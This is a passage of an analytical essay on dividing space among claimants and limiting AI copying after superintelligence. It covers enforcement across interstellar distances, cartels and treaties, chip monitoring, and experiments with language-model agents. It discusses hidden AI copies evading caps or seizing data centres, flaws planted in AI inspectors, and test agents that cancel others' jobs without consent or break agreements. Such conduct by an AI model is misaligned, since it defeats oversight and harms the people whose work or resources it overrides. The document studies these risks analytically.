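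Yet agreement is easier before anyone knows which galaxies are rich, because nobody has a reason to fight for a particular one. Claimants could also each hold a small percentage of every galaxy. This would spread the risk of getting a poor one, but all the owners of a galaxy would then have to agree on how to use it.

Trade could later correct a bad division of space, but the fairness objection is strongest when claims can be traded. In the *AI 2040* epilogue, people can sell their claims for assets on Earth, and the already rich end up with far more of the cosmos. The essay compares this to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It proposes shares that nobody may sell, pledge as security or lease for thousands of years, on the grounds that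 extra resources could give people additional years of life.

A ban on sales would prevent the poor from selling too cheaply. But it would also stop someone who cares only about the next 80 years from exchanging a galaxy for a house, even if they fully understood the galaxy's value. The supplement suggests a waiting period, which would prevent many of the bad sales while interfering less with people who really want to sell.

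*on owning galaxies* makes a more basic objection, that today's property rights are unlikely to survive superintelligence and become ownership of galaxies. Anyone who agrees would have little reason to leave the race in exchange for a legal claim to part of space.

A deed stops the race only if its owner expects it to remain valid until a probe arrives. This conflicts with another of MacAskill's proposals, that major new laws should expire unless people renew them, particularly on questions such as space resources, where nobody yet knows the right answer. He cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years, and the satellite organisation Intelsat, which attracted members partly because its first agreements were temporary. But a deed that lapses after 19 years gives little assurance to an owner whose probe needs more than two million years to reach Andromeda.

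A temporary ban on launches fits his advice better because it leaves the ownership question open. But as the ban neared its end, each rival would have a reason to build launchers so that it could launch on the first day. The parties would also need to limit these preparations, or agree on how to divide space before the ban expired.

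## Whether claims can be enforced across interstellar distances

The value of a claim to a distant star depends on the owner's chance of keeping others away or penalizing them if they come. In 1998, Hanson doubted such claims because the seeds sent out to colonize new systems would travel so fast. By the time the owner sees a violation, the violator may have moved on, and no pursuer could travel much faster.

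Suppose settlers 1,000 light-years from Earth seize someone else's star, and the only fleet that could punish them is on Earth. Light from the seizure reaches Earth 1,000 years later. A fleet that leaves at once at 0.9c arrives at the star in year 2,111, and Earth learns the outcome in year 3,111. If the settlers left the star right after the seizure and headed away from Earth at 0.45c, about the speed of the frontier in the earlier example, a fleet chasing them would catch them in year 4,222, some 2,900 light-years from Earth. If they traveled at 0.8c, it would catch them in year 19,000.

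A punishment that comes 2,111 years late can still deter an offender who is patient enough. It keeps about 81% of its weight at a discount rate of 0.01% a year, but less than a billionth at 1%. Hanson's frontier colonists are harder to deter because they are patient only about things that keep up with the wave, so losing a star they abandoned long ago would hardly matter to them.

### While the centre can still catch up

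In his 2008 account of the frontier, Hanson described a crucial period for enforcement that starts when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes possible. As long as the economy around the Sun is growing or innovating quickly, anyone who leaves in breach of the rules can expect richer and better-equipped pursuers to overrun them later. As growth at the centre slows, such reprisals become harder. Once enough colonists with different aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre have little effect on them.

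For example, suppose some cheats leave at 0.5c and keep going, and pursuers set out 100 years later.

| Pursuers' speed | Length of the chase | Distance from Earth at capture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 125 years | 112 light-years |
| 0.6c | 500 years | 300 light-years |
| 0.51c | 5,000 years | 2,550 light-years |
| 0.5c | never ends | none |

The pursuers' only advantage is a century of better engineering. They lose it if the cheats stop at a star and develop the same engines, or if there are no better engines left to invent.

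Nobody knows how long this period would last, and very fast growth might shorten it. Hanson thought the world economy might start doubling every two weeks sometime this century. At that rate it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year, so it would soon reach the limits of one solar system. The centre would be overwhelmingly strong for a short time and would then stop pulling ahead.

*Outrunning the Law*, a 2015 book chapter by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, considers the extreme case of escaping the law completely. Sandberg later cited it for the point that a group can escape its rivals permanently by settling beyond anywhere they can ever reach. Even a fairly slow group can do this with a big enough head start. But on Ord's figures, even a head start of 10 million years at close to light speed would put only about 0.2% of the galaxies beyond pursuit, so permanent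 escape is a small part of the enforcement problem. Most offenders would stay within reach in principle, but enforcers might take millions of years to get to them.

### Ways to hold settlers to their shares

One way round the delay is to build the agreed shares into every probe, as in the proposal for an AI nightwatchman. No fleet would then be needed to enforce the claims, because a probe that follows its code won't settle a star that belongs to someone else. But everyone has to trust whoever writes the code, and has to trust that it will survive copying and self-improvement for as long as the claims last. The code also has to be on every probe. Hanson thought that even one or two colonists willing to sacrifice anything to win the race might be enough for their way of behaving to prevail near the leading edge after many generations of competition.

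Inspectors could check each probe before launch, at least while all launches start from one solar system. They would have to be honest and find every launcher. Finding them all may be difficult, since the payloads Sandberg considers range from 500 tonnes to less than a millionth of a gram. If inspectors stop 99.9% of illegal launches and there are a thousand attempts, the chance that none gets through is only 37%. Nobody can recall a probe that has escaped, so inspection is much safer during Hanson's crucial period, when the centre can still chase probes that the inspectors missed.

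Guards sent ahead of the settlers could hold each star for its registered owner. A guard would already be there when a trespasser arrived, so enforcement wouldn't be delayed by the distance between stars. However, the guard would have the star's resources to build with, and if it decided to keep the star, the owner may be unable to evict it. The guards would also have to arrive before any trespasser, who could otherwise fortify the star and force them to attack. This would bring back the race that registered ownership was meant to prevent, unless the owners sent the guards jointly and stopped anyone else from launching first.

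Each claimant could also leave property within reach of the others and forfeit it for breaking the rules. A claimant that could steal 100 star systems won't be deterred by the certain loss of a ten-system bond, but a patient one will be deterred by any chance above 10% of losing a bond of 1,000. The claimants have to trust whoever holds the bonds not to seize them on a false charge, and the evidence of a theft 1,000 light-years away will be 1,000 years old when it arrives. Bonds also deter less as holdings on the frontier outgrow those at home, and they don't deter an early cheat who emigrates and leaves nothing behind.

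Neighbours could also recognise each other's borders and act together against anyone who crosses them. Hanson's most extreme example of coordination relies partly on this. In it, a stable central government lasts for a million years, and every colonist works to prevent deviant behaviour in neighbours, descendants and its own future self. Neighbours can respond much sooner than distant enforcers. Between systems 10 light-years apart, the news and a fleet at 0.9c take a total of 21 years to arrive, compared with 2,111 in the first example. But each owner has to trust that most of the others are honest and will take risks to defend a stranger's star.

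A cheat surrounded by honest owners would probably lose, but one at the leading edge has neighbours only behind it and unclaimed stars ahead. If it gets away, its descendants will fill the region beyond, and claims there will depend on their recognition.

Combining inspection with the code would cover some of these gaps. Inspectors could check that every probe carries the code, and the code could require probes to help their neighbours against a rogue. Such a code might itself be a singleton under Bostrom's definition. The arrangement would still depend on almost nobody escaping it in the first few centuries.

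### Attack and defence

How all these methods work depends on defence dominance, a condition in which holding a place takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Sandberg makes the stronger assumption that nobody can profitably take a claimed resource by force, because a civilization able to turn matter into energy can threaten a scorched-earth defence. Suppose an invader uses up resources equivalent to 5 star systems trying to capture 100. If the defenders burn everything before they lose it, the invader ends up 5 systems worse off.

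The defenders' threat to burn their systems deters an invader only if the invader believes it. The invader could offer to let them keep ten systems if they surrender, and they would then do better by accepting than by burning everything. An AI that has visibly committed itself to burning the systems regardless could refuse such offers more credibly than a human government. But if the threat failed, carrying it out would destroy the resources that the property system was meant to save.

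Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. An attacker who hates the defenders, or fears what they might do later, may be satisfied if the defenders burn their own systems. Burning them works especially poorly against a locust, which wanted to burn the matter anyway.

Hanson also assumed that invasion wouldn't be worthwhile, because travel between stars takes so many resources, but he thought that weapons for destroying a colony from a distance might be practical. They couldn't be used to acquire a star, but they could be used to threaten or eliminate its owner. If such weapons were fast and effective, he expected colonists to try harder to hide and to choose unpredictable destinations. This would complicate any system of titles, because an owner in hiding can't easily announce where its borders are.

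In 80,000 Hours' *War in space*, Rob Wiblin compares weapons for a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. A laser powered by a whole galaxy could deliver about 10^35 watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in roughly a thousandth of a second, and it would arrive without warning. But by the time the beam arrived, the image used to aim it would be 5 million years out of date. Projectiles can correct their course on the way, but defenders may see them coming and need only deflect them slightly. Invasion ships have to brake, which makes them conspicuous for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage and that conquest would not be worthwhile.

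Much of this advantage comes from distance, so it is far smaller between neighbouring stars. Neighbours close enough to enforce a border are therefore also close enough to be dangerous. If a habitat drifting in space changes its speed by one metre per second, it will be about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance from its predicted position after 5 million years, which is the age of the attacker's image when a beam arrives from the other galaxy. If the attacker is only 10 light-years away, the image is 20 years old and the habitat is about 630,000 kilometres from its predicted position, less than twice the distance to the Moon. A projectile launched at 0.9c from the other galaxy gives up to 278,000 years of warning, but one launched from 10 light-years away gives at most 13 months.

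Preparing for attack also means using energy less efficiently. Wiblin's well-defended civilization takes its stars apart for fuel and lives in billions of moving habitats instead of building collectors around the stars. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* who put the chance of defence dominance at about 80% acknowledged a similar problem. The most efficient structures in space may be too big to dodge attacks, in which case a civilization would have to give them up to be safe. The commenter's main argument, which Hanson also makes, was that reaching places in space takes a lot of resources, so whoever gets to a place first can protect it with a small fraction of their resources.

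The same commenter's figure of a 20% loss of value from unchecked locusts assumes they would take everything if defence is weak and nothing if it is strong. If they instead took half in the first case and a tenth in the second, the expected loss would be 18%, so the estimate isn't very sensitive to that simplification. It is much more sensitive to the 80% probability that defence is strong, which is one person's judgement and doesn't come from a model. The commenter also thought serious precautions would be necessary while the strength of defence remained uncertain. Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident space warfare favours the defender, and that their confidence surprises him.

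Defence dominance protects whoever already occupies a star, even if someone else owns it, so it is less helpful to property rights than is usually claimed. A thief who has had time to build defences is as hard to remove as a rightful owner. Any prior division of space therefore has to be enforced before anyone lands, because afterwards the first occupant keeps the star. If attack is stronger than defence, a rightful owner might recover a stolen star, but all owners are then at risk of losing theirs.

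Another commenter on the talk raised a moral problem with strong defences. If a distant settlement started torturing its inhabitants, its defences would prevent outsiders from fighting a just war to stop it. Launching the probe that founded the settlement might then be an irreversible mistake.

### Whether a settled cosmos would be at war

Émile P. Torres, who writes about human extinction, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018, and more briefly in Nautilus, that settling space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. Settlers would diverge in body, mind and culture until they could barely understand one another, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. They would have little basis for trust. This leads to what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for protection and the other sees preparations for an attack. The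 lasers that Wiblin's defenders use against projectiles are a good example, because a neighbour can't be sure they are only for defence.

On Earth, people escape this dilemma by forming a government that can punish violence. Torres thinks distance rules that out in space. The planet Gliese 581 d is only about 20 light-years away, but a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take some 80 years to get there, and its report would take another 20 to come back. Torres also doubts that deterrence would work. With billions of civilizations, the victim of an attack might not know whom to retaliate against, and a civilization that feared an attack might strike first even if it did not want to conquer anyone.

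A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, challenges several steps in this argument. Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. According to the reply, just pulling the Milky Way's stars away from one another would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would take at least tens of millions of years. This is a good objection to the claim about the most extreme weapons, but a war could be ruinous without them.

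The reply also attributes human aggression to biological evolution and predicts that civilizations of machines will leave it behind. This is less convincing, because a security dilemma needs only fear and uncertainty, and cautious machines could have both. It also fits poorly with the reply's prediction that an AI devoted to making spaceships would easily defeat one devoted to making paperclips and spread its values through the universe. Selection of this kind favors expansion and doesn't depend on biology.

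The reply's most useful point is that the effect of delay depends on distance. Delays within the solar system are minutes or hours, which hardly matter. Delays between nearby stars are years or decades, comparable to those that ancient empires dealt with, especially if the rulers live much longer than people do now. Only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects that Torres describes. This fits the earlier calculation, in which neighbours could respond in 21 years and Earth in 2,111. But ancient empires also lost distant provinces and fought over borders, so the comparison suggests that order among nearby stars is possible, not that it would be peaceful.

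The reply adds that Torres's reasoning, if sound, would also justify rigid and repressive control of everyone on Earth. But the parallel is weak, because governments on Earth can respond to violence within hours, and Torres's case against a cosmic government is that it could not respond that quickly.

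## Population caps, reproduction treaties and cartels

Copying an AI takes hardware, and nearly all hardware is still on Earth, where an inspector can reach it within a day or so. A limit on copying should therefore be much easier to enforce than a claim to a distant star, and several kinds of limit would need no supreme authority. One state could cap the number of copies within its borders, or several powers could do the same by treaty. AI workers, or the firms that own them, could form a cartel that limits copying to keep pay up. A state could also allow anyone to make a copy as long as they gave it enough capital to live on.

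### What each limit does to pay and output

In the earlier wage model, better technology raised the pay of each of 1,000 copies from $6 to $12 a day, and unrestricted copying then pushed it back to $6, the daily cost of running a copy. If copying stopped sooner, pay would stay above that cost.

| Arrangement | Copies | Daily wage | Daily output | Output left after upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cap or universal treaty | 1,000 | $12.00 | $20,000 | $14,000 |
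| Workers' cartel | 1,577 | $10.00 | $26,290 | $16,830 |
| Endowment rule, at its limit | 2,053 | $9.00 | $30,790 | $18,480 |
| No limit | 5,657 | $6.00 | $56,570 | $22,630 |

The cap doubles the wage but leaves the economy with 38% less than it could have had after covering the cost of running its copies. It also doesn't guarantee that the copies keep the extra pay. A permit to run a copy is worth up to $6 a day, so if the government auctions permits, the copies may have to pay that $6 and be left with what they earned before the cap.

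A cartel would allow more copies than this cap does. It would stop adding copies when the wage fell to $10, because one more copy would then earn $4 above its upkeep but lower the existing members' combined pay by $4. The landowners would lose more than half their rent. If the members owned all the land, they would gain nothing by limiting copies, since the higher wages would come out of their own rent.

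Each of these limits keeps wages up only if it covers every system that can do the work. If a state caps only conscious AIs, employers can use unconscious software that costs $6 a day, and pay falls anyway.

### Copies that come with capital

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which many powerful agencies compete and none is in overall control. Bostrom imagines clans that own property and set their own policies on saving and reproduction. Suppose two clans each have 1,000 members and receive $20,000 a day in rent. One keeps its numbers steady, and its members get $20 each. The other copies itself until it has 3,333 members living on $6 each. The first clan is unaffected as long as nobody redistributes its income. If a government pools the rent and shares it equally, the second clan can keep copying itself until there are 6,667 people living on $6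 each, of whom 5,667 are its own members.

*Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, concludes that offspring should get their resources from their parents and not from a common pool. One participant points out that many people want both to give capital to those who have none and to avoid a huge population living at subsistence, but that continually taking from groups that limit their numbers would produce such a population.

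Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, outline a possible law based on this idea. Anyone who wanted to create a new mind would first have to set aside enough money to give it a good life without further help. The state could also permit some unfunded copies while the economy grew, as long as the population grew no faster. They prefer population controls to the alternative, in which vast numbers of minds might work as hard as possible until they stopped being profitable and somebody switched them off.

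At a return of 5%, an income of $6 a day requires $43,800 of capital. Very patient savers might push the return down to 1%, and the same income would then require $219,000. The rule also caps the population, because the economy's income from property is limited. In the wage model, all the rent from the land would cover the upkeep of at most 2,053 copies, each of which would receive $6 a day from its capital and $9 in wages. If humans kept half the land, the other half could support only about 363 copies.

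An investor could get round this by supplying the $43,800 in exchange for most of the copy's income for ever, which would leave the copy as poor as if it had no capital. The state would have to ban such contracts and stop copies from selling or gambling away their endowments.

Limiting AI reproduction need not be discrimination, even though we don't limit human parents in the same way, if we would accept such a rule for ourselves in similar circumstances. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) make this case with a thought experiment in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, human societies would surely limit births too, perhaps by requiring a bond for each child or issuing permits by quota.

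Rich founders could still endow copies to win elections. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that a founder could share one vote with all of its copies, so that making more copies would not increase the group's voting power.

### When members keep an agreement

Treaties and cartels hold only if their members would rather keep to them than cheat. Suppose each member earns C a week while everyone complies, D while it cheats undetected, and P after the others find out and the agreement collapses. Detection takes k weeks. Let δ be the value today of a dollar received next week, which is close to 1 for a patient agent. A member does at least as well by complying when

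δ^k ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

The right-hand side rises with the gain from cheating, and the left-hand side falls when agents are impatient or detection is slow. In the repeated game described earlier, C was 3, D was 5 and P was 1, so the right-hand side is one half. An agent with a discount rate of 5% a year would comply even if detection took 13 years.

This assumes that the weekly gain from cheating stays constant. A fishing boat that ignores its quota can catch only a limited amount each week, but secret copies of an AI can make more copies. If they double every week, 1,000 of them become 1,024,000 in ten weeks. A human population that doubles every 25 years grows by about half a percent in those ten weeks.

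Suppose a cheat gains as much in the first week as it would lose each week after the agreement collapsed, and the gain then doubles weekly. To an agent that discounts by 0.1% a week, or about 5% a year, losing that amount every week forever is as bad as losing about 1,000 times as much at once. The agent is therefore better off complying if inspectors catch cheats within nine weeks, when the total gain is about 511 times the first week's, but better off cheating if they take ten, when it is about 1,023 times. An agent that discounts by only 0.01% a week would comply if detection took up to 13 weeks, which is only four weeks longer.

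The formula also assumes that the others can still punish the cheat once they catch it, which may not be true after ten weeks of doubling.

Cheating in a large cartel is tempting even without this growth. In the workers' cartel above, a member who secretly makes one copy gains $4 a day, while each of the others loses about a quarter of a cent, which is too little to detect from their own pay.

### Guilds, oil, births and whales

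Guilds kept up the pay of skilled workers by limiting how many people could learn a trade. Adam Smith recorded in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a master cutler in Sheffield could have only one apprentice at a time. A master hatter anywhere in England could have at most two, and the fine for exceeding the limit was £5 a month. But customers could go elsewhere, and Smith advised anyone who wanted decent work to have it done in the suburbs, beyond the guild's control, and smuggle it into town.

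OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, had trouble with both outsiders and its own members. In the early 1980s, high prices encouraged drilling in places such as the North Sea, while several members pumped more than their quotas. Saudi Arabia, almost alone in trying to hold up the price, cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 2.5 million in mid-1985. It then gave up and increased production, and the price fell from about $30 a barrel in late 1985 to about $12 the following summer. Other AIs could undercut a cartel of copies far sooner than an oil company could develop a new field.

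China's birth limits show how much force a single state may need to enforce a cap. Fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979, just before the one-child limit became national. Even so, the campaign of 1983 involved about 21 million sterilisations, many of them forced. In 2015 about 13 million people, roughly 1% of the population, had no household registration, many of them because their parents had broken the birth rules. A hidden 1% matters little among humans, whose generations take 25 years, but if AI copies doubled weekly, a hidden 1% would outnumber the registered population within seven weeks.

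Treaties have worked better with inspectors. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union, a member of the international whaling convention, reported killing 2,710 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere, but its fleets had killed more than 48,000. Large-scale cheating mostly ended after 1972, when international observers began to travel on the ships. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated 2,692 by 1991, and each posted inspectors outside one of the other's factories. Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

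A cap on AI copies would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Arms inspectors knew what to look for because missiles are large and come from a known kind of factory, whereas an extra copy of an AI looks like any other file.

### Clans that act as one

A group of copies with the same goals might avoid the cheating problem. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. Such a group could save a copy of a worker at its most alert, run it for an hour on a task, delete it and start again from the saved version. He thinks this could multiply productivity several times on short tasks. Regularly replacing the copies would also stop their values from drifting apart.

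This kind of clan could decide how many copies to make and keep to its decision without any law or contract. Shulman's example is a clan that has spent heavily on improving its members' skills. If it copied them freely, their wages would fall to subsistence and it would recover little of what it spent. If it limits copying, it can charge more and pay for further improvements. No member has a reason to break the limit, since its gain from an extra copy would be a loss to the others, whose interests it shares.

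If Hanson is right that a clan of copies of one person could fill a large part of a trade, cartels among AIs may be far more stable than OPEC. But a clan can restrict only its own numbers. Once its wages rise enough to cover another clan's training costs, the other clan will enter the trade. Higher profits also might not benefit the individual copies, because a clan willing to delete its members may spend the money on something else.

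These clans would be harder for a state to regulate. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that threats of personal punishment do little to deter someone who would gladly die for the group. The state would have to threaten the group's goals or penalise its creators. Bostrom and Shulman also expect better coordination among firms to make cartels easier to form, and such cartels could resist the government trying to regulate them.

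### Selection among states that hold back

Even a perfectly enforced population cap limits only those subject to it. Bostrom argues that if one power restrains competition within its borders, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", between that power and its rivals.

Suppose two blocs each own half the land in the wage model. One caps its copies at 500, and the other lets them multiply to about 2,830. After upkeep, the first has $7,000 a day to spend and the second about $11,300. The second can spend the difference on new territory or weapons. Bostrom adds that the first bloc might foresee this and drop its cap long before anyone threatened it.

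Shulman thought the contest could be very quick. If economies of uploads doubled every few weeks, a country with a major advantage in productivity or growth could soon become stronger than all the others. He expected countries with strict rules either to abandon them or to fall under the influence of a country without them. Bostrom and his co-authors similarly worry that states that pass laws to protect digital workers from mistreatment could lose ground to states that don't.

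The argument also requires that the stronger bloc can take what the weaker one has. If the capped bloc can hold its land, it keeps its $7,000 a day however rich its neighbour becomes. Assadi lists this defensive advantage as an alternative to a world government. Bostrom partly concedes the point in a footnote, saying that strict enforcement of property rights might limit the loss to resources that the worthwhile agents never owned. The capped bloc would then lose the race for unclaimed territory but survive.

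The premise is weakest for the clans that Shulman describes. He imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This prospect would horrify individuals who value their own lives. A clan that deletes and replaces its members every day might accept it, as long as it could rebuild with what it captured. A power's ability to keep what it has would then depend on defence dominance, because the threat of retaliation would no longer be enough to deter an attack.

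Safe borders also don't keep wages high in the capped bloc. If employers there can hire foreign copies over a network for $6 a day, pay in the bloc falls to $6 as well. To prevent this, the bloc would have to restrict imported work, and its landowners would lose rent as a result.

A treaty that included every power would remove the problem of outsiders, if the members could check on one another. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams made up of copies from each member's ruling clan. A team would search a country for violations and could send out only short, public messages. The members would then reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't take military secrets home. Shulman expects that enough such teams could join the members into a singleton.

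### Whether counting chips could verify a cap

Recent proposals to monitor hardware mostly aim to control the training of dangerous AI, but they could also help enforce a limit on copying. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what large data centres are doing, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It warns that many of these tools don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

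Hardware is a good place to look for cheating because software can't multiply without it. A cheat that turns 1,000 copies into 1,024,000 needs about 1,000 times as many chips. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, and each chip takes months to produce, so a cheat can't keep doubling every week for long unless it already has a hidden stock of chips.

Such stocks could be large. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each chip could run ten copies of an AI, 140,000 chips could run 1.4 million. A site with 15 H100s would also fall below the draft treaty's threshold, and 1,000 such sites could run 150,000 copies at the same rate.

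Registering chips also doesn't limit how much work copies can do. If better software let each chip do ten times as much, the same legal hardware would supply ten times the labour. Counting copies instead wouldn't limit it either, because a copy that runs 100 times as fast can do the work of 100. A limit meant to keep wages up would have to restrict total computing power, and the parties would have to tighten it as software improved.

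Registering hardware could probably show that no country was secretly building a population of AI copies many times larger than it had declared. It would be much less reliable at finding hidden copies that made up only 1% of the population. That may be good enough for a treaty on wages, because a small amount of extra labour lowers pay only slightly. It is less reassuring if the hidden copies plan to seize registered data centres, which would let them multiply without new chips.

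Inspectors would also need to know what was running on the registered machines. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that would have full access to a private computer, report only whether it had found a violation, and then discard its memories. Its code could be public so every party could check it. But if one country is much better at writing software, it might hide a flaw that the others can't find. A less skilled country could write the inspector instead and let the more skilled one examine it, but this works only if the less skilled country can write a good enough inspector.

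## What experiments with competing AI agents show

Researchers can put language models into small artificial economies and watch what they do, though they cannot stage a race to settle the stars. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a game called GovSim, in which five AI agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chose its catch, the agents discussed the results, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the limit of 100 tons. The lake could therefore supply each agent with 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each took 12 tons, the stock would fall to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and the agents would empty the lake in the third. Two other versions of the game used the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

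Most models ruined the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Conversation between the agents reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer who cared only about its own profit joined four established agents, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

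Those models are now old. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer ones, mostly small, in a harsher fishery where an agent that can't meet its need for seven tons a month drops out for good. With plenty of fish, at least one agent was still fishing after 12 months in 72.5% of runs, but all the agents avoided starvation in only 52.5%. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, those figures fell to 20% and zero. The two games differ too much for an exact comparison, but newer models don't reliably preserve a commons.

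### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the choice between a market order and central coordination. It uses 77 scenarios in which several people need the same limited resource. In some runs, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message each other.

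In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes included in a software release before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine appointments to fit them in. The table gives the results for two Claude models. The first two settings are scored as a percentage of the best possible outcome, and the clinic by the percentage of urgent patients seen in time without the displaced patient losing out.

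| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

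Much of the gap came from poor teamwork. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the fourth setting, the agent placing the order had nearly always received the special request, but often ordered before reading it.

The coordinator resembled a singleton in that it knew everyone's needs and controlled the whole resource, but its only goal was to serve its users, which nobody can assume of a singleton. The separate agents were not a market, because nobody owned a share of the resource and nothing had a price. If four researchers had each owned a quarter of the computing budget, one whose job could wait could have sold her share to one with a deadline, and nobody could have cancelled anyone else's work. Instead, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about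 four to seven times per run. The runs also covered only a night or a morning, too short for anyone to save or build a reputation. The result is therefore better evidence against an open commons than against a market order.

Remedies other than a coordinator also worked. When the programmers' agents knew which changes mattered most, Opus 5 agents with no one in charge did better than the coordinator. With firmer instructions about booking, the clinic's separate agents reached 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, also well above their coordinators. In the fourth setting, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded when software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again and 47% when only a team leader could place the order. A shared rule can therefore serve some of the functions of a central authority, although in these cases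 somebody outside the group had to write the rule.

Agents can also use too little of a resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, but groups running a model called Sol averaged six. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number and fell to about five when all nine received the same number. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, so the clans of copies described earlier could interfere with each other even if they shared every goal.

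### Contracts and punishment

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether institutions help agents that care only about their own score. In one of its four games, two agents earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 3 and the other gets nothing. Cheating therefore earns an extra point whatever the other agent does. If the two first sign a contract that a lone cheat must give the victim 2 points, the cheat ends up with 1 and the victim with 2. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

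The agents designed such contracts themselves and voted on them. In other versions they could hand their decision to a mediator, or play the same partner repeatedly. The researchers then simulated selection by giving the best-scoring models a growing share of the population. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the agents achieved across all four games.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of six models | After selection |
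|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection removed the little cooperation there was when agents had no institutions, but with institutions it removed the models that cooperated badly. This is some of the best experimental support for a market order, since selection for selfish success need not destroy cooperation if agreements are enforceable. Reputation was much less effective. Agents that met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record achieved only 23% to 32% of the gain.

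The contracts worked because the game collected every payment automatically. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated agreements in ordinary language and then chose whether to keep them. They often broke agreements when it was convenient. Telling them not to do this reduced the cheating, but they often earned much less as a result.

Leaving enforcement to the agents has worked badly so far. Among humans, people who can pay to punish free riders often sustain cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the same option brought no improvement, partly because the models punished those who contributed most. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with those from an outside program that searched for effective ones. The program settled on punishing low contributors, while the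 agents tended to avoid penalising members of their own group, and one group required everyone to contribute only 1% of their wealth.

Rehm's agents could write binding laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. When fish were plentiful, this raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the evidence for the improvement is weak after accounting for the number of comparisons. In the lake that could not feed everyone, only 1 of 40 groups avoided starvation. Agents often proposed expelling members to save the rest, then voted the proposals down. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the number to 6 of 40, which could be chance. These agents also passed slightly fewer laws than the voters had, so this isn't a clean test of central power. Giving the group a shared reserve at the start raised the number from 1 to 11.

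### Prices, loans and taxes

Rehm's agents could legislate catch limits, but neither fishery started with saleable shares of the lake, the remedy economists would try first. The evidence on trade comes from other settings and is mixed. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic experiments in which buyers and sellers call out offers, with language models as the traders. Human traders usually find the price that balances supply and demand. The models approached it more slowly or never reached it, and they missed more of the potential gains from trade.

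Auctions designed for AI agents have done better. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents running a cheap model bought and sold pieces of research work. They recovered 82% of a stronger model's advantage in accuracy at about a tenth of its cost, and made a profit. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), however, five firms sold the same product for a simulated year, and competition could drive their prices below cost. A firm designed to keep its prices steady could prevent this, but such firms were not enough under harder conditions.

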